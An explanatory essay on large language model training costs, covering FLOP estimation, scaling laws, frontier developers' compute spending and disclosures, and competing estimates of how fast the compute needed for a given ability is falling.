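# Does the training cost of large language models mark a hard barrier, or leave room for large efficiency gains?

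## What is a training run, and what makes it expensive?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust using examples instead of developers writing the rules by hand. This process is called training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that keep tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Whether costs this high will keep limiting who can build such models, or how good the models can get, depends on what the money buys and how fast developers learn to train models for less.

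### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

The adjustable numbers in a model are called its parameters. Most are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often a single token, and a rare one may be split into several.

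In pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a passage. An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that did follow and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model with broad knowledge that can do little except continue a text. Post-training then makes it useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, so a cost estimate for pretraining alone leaves out more than it did in 2020.

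Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy, measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. OpenAI reports the same quantity as log-perplexity. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero, while a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. Loss is a convenient measure because it falls smoothly as training grows, but users care about what a model can do, and the same drop in loss can greatly improve one ability and barely affect another.

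### Counting the operations

Researchers measure the work of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. For most language models a short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The 6 comes from counting the operations for each parameter and each token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP.

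The backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer needs two calculations of that size. One finds how the loss would change if the layer's weights changed, which determines how to adjust them. The other finds how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer before it needs for its own correction. Each takes 2 FLOP, as does the forward pass, for a total of 6. The same breakdown applies beyond language models, and *TESSERA v2* (2026) uses these three equal parts to estimate the compute for models of the Earth's surface.

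The rule is an approximation that omits most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. According to the derivation in *CWM* (2025), this computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the passage. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their models mostly read 1,024 tokens at a time. For Meta's Llama 2 models, which read 4,096, the fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% above the rule's estimate for the smallest model and 20% above it for the largest. An error of 20% matters little in a debate about factors of ten, though it would be larger for very long passages.

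The count also has to reflect how many parameters process each token, and how many times. Many recent models contain separate blocks, or "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N means the active parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token, takes roughly as much compute per token to train as an ordinary model with 50 billion. Looped models pass a token through the same block several times. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) counts every pass, so its compute figure is higher than the parameter count alone would suggest. Reinforcement learning adds further compute because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

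### From operations to dollars

By the rule above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would train an ordinary model of 900 billion parameters on about 18.5 trillion tokens. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers. No large run sustains its peak speed throughout, because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips and stand idle when a machine fails. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into useful training work, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for this example.

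Each chip then delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $140 million. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 29,000 chips.

In this calculation, the FLOP the model needs, the share of chip time wasted, and the price of a chip-hour can each fall independently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the same chain in two steps. Hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. The table shows the effect of improving each quantity separately, then all three together, using invented but modest improvements.

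| Case | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 10^26 FLOP, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | 69 million | $139 million |
| A better method needs a quarter of the FLOP | 17 million | $35 million |
| Utilisation rises to 50% | 56 million | $111 million |
| The hourly price falls to $1.50 | 69 million | $104 million |
| All of these at once | 14 million | $21 million |

The improvements multiply, so modest progress in several areas can cut the cost of a run by a factor of more than six. Some can improve further than others. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from it. The hourly price also has to be considered together with the chip's speed, because a new chip that costs twice as much per hour but works four times as fast halves the cost of the run.

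Developers can also fit a large model into limited memory by doing more arithmetic. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes a common technique in which the system discards intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them for the backward pass. This adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 counted in the formula.

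Hourly prices can rise. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract climbed from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected newer chips to push it down. By mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for actual transactions and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. Contract, transaction and advertised prices don't form a single series, but the example run would cost $118 million at the lowest of these prices and $245 million at the highest. By late November rental prices were falling, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

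All of these figures cover one successful run on rented chips. They exclude salaries, data, and the experiments and abandoned models that come before the final run. A developer who buys the chips outright needs far more money upfront.

### How loss falls with scale

The cost of a run would matter less if small runs gave results as good as large ones. Scaling laws describe how far they fall short. The most widely used form is

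L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

In the formula, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Some loss remains because text is partly unpredictable, since several words could reasonably continue most sentences. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these added losses shrink as N and D grow.

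A team at DeepMind published this law in 2022, and it usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model the team trained to test it. The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that they did not match the reported curve; the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

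L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a size penalty of about 0.08, a data penalty of about 0.075, and a predicted loss of about 1.97. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by roughly a fifth and leaves the data penalty unchanged. Doubling the tokens as well cuts the data penalty by a similar proportion. Together, the two doublings quadruple the compute and lower the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.94.

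Because compute depends on N multiplied by D, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against training data. A huge model trained on little text performs badly, and so does a small model trained on a vast amount. Under the corrected law, the best balance is around 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio in the 10^26 example. These constants are specific to one kind of model, trained in one way on one body of text, and a better training method would produce a different curve.

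### What counts as an efficiency gain

Suppose a team needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain loss. It then changes its method, perhaps with a better rule for updating the parameters, and reaches the same loss with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The new method has a compute efficiency gain of 4. At the prices in the worked example, the bill falls from about $14 million to $3.5 million.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general definition, called compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C) to reach the same level, the gain is f(C). The gain can vary with C, so a method might save a factor of 2 on small runs and a factor of 10 on large ones. A single number such as "4 times" is therefore clear only if the gain is constant or readers know which size of run it refers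 to.

Instead of saving compute, the team can keep spending 10^25 FLOP and get a better model. The old method would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, provided that the gain holds at the larger size. This larger, hypothetical figure is usually called *effective compute*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any such figure depends on how performance is measured. A change to post-training may have no effect on pretraining loss but greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given score on a mathematics test. A claim that training has become, say, four times more efficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of performance the models had to match.

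### Two meanings of "barrier"

People who call training cost a barrier may mean that it limits how capable models can become, because at some point the next improvement would need more computing power than anyone could supply. Or they may mean that it limits who can afford to build models, a limit that could be severe even while the richest developers continued to advance.

A fourfold efficiency gain cuts the catch-up cost, the cost of matching an earlier model's abilities, to a quarter for anyone who knows the method. It need not make the best model any cheaper, because a leading developer can apply the same method to a run as large as before. A small laboratory may therefore become able to afford last year's abilities without getting any closer to affording this year's.

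When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, its training cost could support opposite conclusions. That June, Li estimated in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda, that training the model would take a single chip 355 years and cost $4.6 million even at the lowest cloud price available. This was a prohibitive amount for a university department or a small company to risk on one run. A few weeks later, Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that the sum was insignificant beside the investment budgets of the largest technology companies, and expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times larger at firms such as Google and Facebook within months. Projects did grow that much, but it took years.

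OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Its paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also counts 6 FLOP per parameter per token in its compute appendix, which gives a total of about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. On the chips of the worked example, at $2 an hour, the same run would take about 219,000 chip-hours and cost about $440,000. That is less than a tenth of Li's estimate, even with no improvement in the training method. The 10^26 FLOP run is more than 300 times as large.

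## How much do developers spend on frontier models, and on what?

Li estimated GPT-3's training cost by multiplying chip time by a cloud rental rate. A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay that rate, so the estimated cost of a training run depends on how much of the hardware's purchase price the researcher assigns to that run. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, that choice changes the estimate by a factor of 20.

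In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared different ways of calculating training costs for models going back to 2016. The researchers were from Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models.

### Three ways to price a model

The study's preferred method counts the electricity a run uses and the value its hardware loses during the run. It assumes that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. A cluster that cost $800 million, built from chips that went on sale two years before the run, would be worth about $420 million when the run began. A three-month run would use up roughly 8% of that, or $34 million. These inputs are illustrative, but the result is close to the study's figures for GPT-4, which are $800 million to buy the hardware and $40 million for the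 run, including electricity.

The $40 million is the cost of the run to a company that already has a cluster and will have other work for it afterwards. A newcomer that wanted to own its chips would have needed the $800 million before it could start. The $40 million also depends on the assumed rate of depreciation. The H100's rental price rose between October 2025 and October 2026, so the chip was probably not losing 28% of its value a year over that period.

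The second method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price, as Li did. Its cost estimates are about twice as high on average as the first method's, because most leading developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates. Cottier and colleagues trust it more for growth rates than for the cost of any one model.

Their third method is meant to cover all of a model's development, including staff, experiments and failed attempts. It takes much more work, and the team applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. For the experiments, they multiplied the compute of the final training run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, based on what was known about the development of a few older models. For staff, they estimated how much time each model's listed contributors spent on it and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year,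 including company shares.

The first method produced the study's best-known result, that the cost of a final training run at the frontier had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. The estimate from cloud prices was 2.5. The team's summary for Epoch AI, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), puts the number of models at up to 45. The study counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out, however well it performed.

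### Chips, servers and salaries

The breakdown below gives each item's share of the cost under the first method, averaged over the frontier models, and under the third method, for the four models the team studied in detail.

| Item | Share of hardware and energy | Share of full development cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 44% | roughly a quarter to a third |
| Other server parts | 29% | 15–22% |
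| Networking between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Energy | about 10% | 2–6% |
| Research and engineering staff | not counted | 29–49% |

AI chips account for less than half of the hardware bill because a cluster also needs other processors, memory and fast links between machines. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of these models.

The staff share is less certain than the rest. Much of it is equity, which is hard to value at a fast-growing private firm. Without equity, the staff share drops to 19–33%. It also varies by country. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts pay at about $350,000 a year for junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A training run with ten times the compute needs ten times the chip-hours but not ten times the researchers, so these percentages from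 2020–2023 probably overstate staff's share of the cost of the largest runs since then.

### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues extended the trend to forecast the cost of later runs. GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023. Growth of 2.4 times a year over the 3.8 years to the start of 2027 multiplies that by about 28, which gives $1.1 billion. They concluded that by then only the best-funded organisations could afford to train frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected costs to rise even faster, and had said that in 2024 developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run.

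Epoch AI's more recent data show slower growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch's database up to July 2026, priced by the first method in 2023 dollars. The record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4's $40 million, which implies about $400 million. The trend of 2.4-fold growth a year would have reached about $740 million by that month. Since GPT-4, the record has grown about 2.0 times a year, the bottom of the study's range.

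The record would have to rise about two and a half times in the last months of 2026 for the forecast to come true on time. This is possible because costs vary widely around the trend, and a single very large run can raise the record a lot. The database also covers only some models, and Epoch AI may add estimates for recent ones later. But more and more of its estimates are for models whose developers do not publish which chips they used or how long the run took, and its estimates for one large developer have turned out to be too high.

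### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, made the same points on social media that day and added that some of the models had needed considerably less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

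Developers usually keep such numbers from their competitors. McCandlish accepted that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic, but he thought the matter had become too important to keep secret. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their AI laws, and a rule based only on compute would miss some very capable models.

The LessWrong thread also gives an example of an outside estimate going wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had put the initial pretraining of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He inferred the models' size partly from what Anthropic appeared to earn on each token it sold, then assumed a ratio of training tokens to parameters. After the disclosure, he revised both the size and the ratio. The last row of the table gives the cost implied by his original and revised estimates, assuming 40% utilisation and $2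 an hour, as in the earlier worked example.

| | Before the disclosure | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Rental cost | $210 million | $100 million |

In this kind of estimate, the number of tokens is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. Overestimating the size by 40% roughly doubles the compute. Nesov's cost estimate changed less than his compute estimate because he also switched from assuming 8-bit numbers to assuming 16-bit ones. An H100 processes 16-bit numbers half as fast, so a quarter of the operations still took half the chip time.

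Most of the Claude models of 2026 therefore probably cost less to train than the $140 million in the earlier example, and some much less. The first method of Cottier and colleagues gives about half the rental figure, so the ceiling would be closer to $70 million, less than twice their estimate for GPT-4. Reinforcement learning might raise these costs somewhat, since chips tend to run further below their peak speed while a model is generating text.

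The disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, and Nesov suspects that the largest, Mythos and Fable, are among the exceptions. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $420 million to rent on the same assumptions. The disclosure also reveals nothing directly about OpenAI or Google. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data.

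### What this does to the forecast

The figure for GPT-4 and most of the trend up to 2023 hold up, because Cottier and colleagues took chip types, chip numbers and run lengths from developers or credible press reports where they could, instead of inferring them from a model's price or abilities. The newer estimates are less reliable. Epoch AI calls its own figure for OpenAI's o1 model, 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a "speculative guesstimate", and it rests on assumptions about which model o1 started from and how little compute its post-training used. If similar estimates for other secretive developers are also too high, the record run of 2026 may have cost less than $400 million, and the billion-dollar run is further away than the data suggest.

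A more serious problem is that "frontier" can mean either the models trained with the most compute or the most capable models. The study selected models by training compute, then drew a conclusion about who could afford frontier models. In 2023 these were mostly the same models. By 2026 some of the most capable models had cost well below the record to train, while Epoch AI thought xAI had probably trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficiently for their size. Even if a developer spends a billion dollars on a training run, that won't show that a leading model has to cost that much.

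According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to hold back its research. Anthropic's own plans may not fit this prediction. Nesov expects the company's next large model to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost about $2 billion on rented H100s and less on newer chips. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov expects it to start in January 2027. If he is right about the size, Cottier and colleagues' forecast was roughly a year early.

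### Experiments cost more than the final run

Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it for experiments, for generating synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to accounts it filed that October before selling shares to the public (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

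Even if research took only half of the compute spending, it used about $4.5 billion in six months, enough to rent H100s for 32 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Anthropic released only a handful of models in that time, most of them trained with less compute than that, so the final runs can account for only a small part of the total.

The rest pays for work that estimates of a model's cost rarely include. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, so researchers test it at several sizes before using it in a full run. They also compare mixtures of training data, repeat failed runs and abandon some models. The factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used for this work looks too low for Anthropic in 2026. With $4.5 billion of research compute, even a factor of 4 would imply $1.1 billion of final runs in half a year, or eight runs of the full 10^26 FLOP.

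Anthropic is not unusual in this. Epoch AI found that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, each spent far more of it on experiments than on final training runs. This matters for the cost of catching up, because these two evidently could not skip most of the trial and error, even though followers can read about methods that already work. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model also covers only the final run, not the research before it.

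Figures on how developers divide their research compute are scarce. Anthropic published some in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, partly because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other research inputs. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI systems used about 12%. These categories describe who did the work and why, but do not separate experiments from final runs. One week is also a short sample, since a single large run would shrink every other share.

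### Company budgets

Next to the budgets of the companies that pay for them, single runs look small.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at $2 an hour | $0.14 billion |
| Most expensive run in Epoch AI's data to July 2026 | about $0.4 billion |
| Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | nearly $10 billion |
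| Anthropic's operating expenses, third quarter of 2026 | $17.5 billion |
| OpenAI's total costs, 2025 | $34 billion |

Anthropic nearly broke even on these sums. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a bigger liability as the company became more valuable. For the first nine months of the year, the research firm Sacra gives an operating loss of $1.26 billion, which is a much better guide to the cost of building and running AI models than the net loss of $104 billion.

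Part of the third-quarter increase in Anthropic's compute spending came from higher prices, so its computing power grew more slowly than its spending. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute took 58% of the company's revenue that quarter, up from about 48% in the second. The company blamed the $5 billion it spent on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones.

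OpenAI has lost far more on its operations. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Radar Digital, which summarised Kaplan's post in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), also reported a forecast that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash.

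Company budgets have also grown faster than the cost of the largest runs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and more than twenty times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. The cost of the most expensive training run has only doubled each year since GPT-4, so even that run is a shrinking share of a leading developer's spending.

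Developers have committed even larger sums to future spending. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, according to Nolan, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It expects long-term capacity to replace the expensive short-term contracts. A smaller developer that cannot sign long-term contracts has to keep renting at the higher price, so it pays more than Anthropic for the same number of operations.

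## How fast is the computing power needed for a given ability falling?

A developer who waits a year can match an existing model with less training compute than its makers used, but how much less is uncertain. In Epoch AI's survey of the research, most central estimates of the yearly gain lie between a factor of 3 and a factor of 20, and the error bars across the estimates range from 1.1 to 300. These rates mainly describe the compute needed to match an existing model, not the compute needed to train the best one.

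The cleanest experiment would be to train models at the same scale with methods from different years and compare the results. At frontier scale this would cost as much as the original runs, so researchers mostly use existing models. They need each model's release date, training compute and some measure of performance. Many developers keep the compute secret, and few tests stay useful for long, since nearly every 2025 model gets full marks on a test that was hard for 2019 models.

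Some researchers fit a single equation to many models. Others pick a level of performance and track the smallest amount of training compute used to reach it over time.

### Fitting one equation to many models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 for which they could find the size, the amount of training data, the date and a test score. The scores were for Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, text collections long used to test language models.

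They started with the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and made it depend on time. They replaced the model size N with an effective size, N × e^(α′t), and the amount of training data D with an effective amount, D × e^(β′t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. If α′ were 0.5, a model with 1 billion parameters would do as well as a model from the year before with 1.65 billion. Compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows by a factor of e^(α′ + β′) each year.

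The team tried about 90 versions of this equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI reports that updated data later widened this interval to between 1.5 and 64 but did not change the central figure.

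One advantage of the approach is that it doesn't require choosing a particular level of performance, because the fit in effect averages over all of them, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains. But the approach needs a lot of data, which is scarce, and it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

The result is also hard to verify over long periods. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain even half that large between any two models in their data. Developers also increased compute about a millionfold over the same years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute statistically.

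### What if some laboratories have better methods?

The equation has a variable for the date but none for the laboratory, so it treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how this can distort the estimate.

Suppose one laboratory has unusually good methods and trains a market-leading model on a modest amount of data. A rival with weaker methods uses ten times as much data and reaches the same loss. An analyst who assumes that both used equally good methods will conclude that the extra data made no difference. The analyst will then attribute too much of the improvement in models over the years to the passage of time, and so overestimate the rate of progress in methods. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate will be too low, because the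 analyst will attribute to data some of the improvement that came from better methods.

Whitfill simulated the effect using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate from the fit was 16.5% when the correlation between good methods and large datasets was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much he assumed the laboratories differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

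He also offered some evidence about the direction of the real bias. In experiments that hold the training method fixed, the data exponent β is about 0.37, but the 2024 study's fit gave about 0.04. The rate of progress is the effect of time divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. Dividing the whole estimate's growth rate by nine would reduce the gain from 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year.

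Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the ninefold figure is probably much too large, though the bias may still be real. The exponent of 0.37 describes only the part of the loss that training can remove, which is the part above the constant E. The preferred equation in the 2024 study has no E, so its curve must account for the whole loss and will be flatter whether or not laboratories differ. Leaving out E also shrinks the effect of time, and the rate depends on the ratio between that effect and the exponent. Ho and colleagues report that including E makes little difference to their halving time.

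### Test scores in place of loss

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to vary compute while keeping the method the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) partly do this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and measure performance by what models can do instead of by their loss.

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. The team combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of ability, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. Each model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

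They then related ability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

k measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the method. The researchers found k using three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained several sizes within each family with the same data and methods, so differences in skill between laboratories could not distort k. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving one year's increase in ability through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

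This estimate is weak because k is based on only twelve models. The original Llama family implies a yearly gain of 5 times and Llama 2 a gain of 4 times, but Llama 3.1 implies 20 times. Extra compute seemed to help less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to better methods. The researchers found no reason for the difference and gave a range of 1 to 50 times.

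Other choices move the result a long way:

| Method in the 2025 study | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5 | 2.6–4.8 |
| One regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Least compute at a fixed level of ability | 10 | 2–400 |

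The low figures in the third and fourth rows are probably underestimates. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. The regression in the fifth row includes the date to prevent this, but compute and methods improved over the same period, so their effects are still hard to separate.

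The main estimate leaves out distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Distilled models appear to need little compute partly because their compute figures omit the compute used for the stronger model. Including them lowers the estimate only slightly, from 6 to about 5.

### Following the cheapest model at each level

The last row of the table comes from a more direct method. Ho and colleagues took a narrow band of ability, found the first model to reach it, then looked for later models that each used less compute than any earlier model in the band. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute.

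This method needs no equation linking compute to ability and addresses the catch-up question directly, but it leaves very few points on each line. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. This difference mostly shows that xAI had trained its model less efficiently than OpenAI. Treating it as a trend would imply that the compute needed falls fivefold every month, or by a factor of 5^12 (about 240 million) in a year.

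The researcher Aaron Scher used this as his main method in December 2025. For models released between 2023 and 2025, he combined Epoch AI's compute figures with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. He drew a separate line for each level of the index, in steps of five points. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of almost 60 in an average weighted toward the levels he trusted more. At those rates, the compute needed for a given score halves every two or three months.

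As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in that time corresponds to about 40-fold in a year. A single pair proves little, but both models came from the same developer and were efficient for their time, which makes the comparison fairer.

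One critic objected that a few wasteful models drove the result. Many people believe that Meta, with its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and xAI, with Grok 3, used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach some level, the next one to reach it will look like a breakthrough. This happened at one level of Scher's index, which Grok 3 reached first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, and the trend line for that level shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 30,000 a year.

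Scher repeated the analysis without the suspect models. The weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the claim that these models were responsible. The critic also objected that a sound method shouldn't give 2 at one level of the index and 30,000 at another. Scher agreed that people shouldn't put much confidence in any single number, but pointed out that even the slower lines mostly fell faster than 3-fold a year. His own estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

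By the end, Scher and the critic disagreed very little about how fast the compute needed to catch up falls. Scher predicted that by September 2026, matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient model from September 2025, would take 20 times less compute, and the critic predicted about 13 times less. The critic still thought that catching up with Grok should have a separate rate from catching up with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. That seems right, because a follower can quickly overtake an inefficient leader without being especially good, and an average over both kinds of leader wouldn't describe either one accurately.

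### Post-training, secret compute and tuning to the test

The 2024 study covers only pretraining. The later studies use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, but their compute figures for most models cover little besides pretraining. This makes recent models appear to have used less compute than they did. Scher thought the omission harmless because post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the great majority of the models he studied, though Grok 4 was an exception.

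Nobody has a good estimate of how fast post-training is becoming more efficient, because developers publish so little about the computing it uses. Epoch AI lists a figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic, which Anthropic called informal and did not explain. It also lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, brought an efficiency gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. These models need more computing each time someone uses them, so part of that gain comes from shifting computing from training to use.

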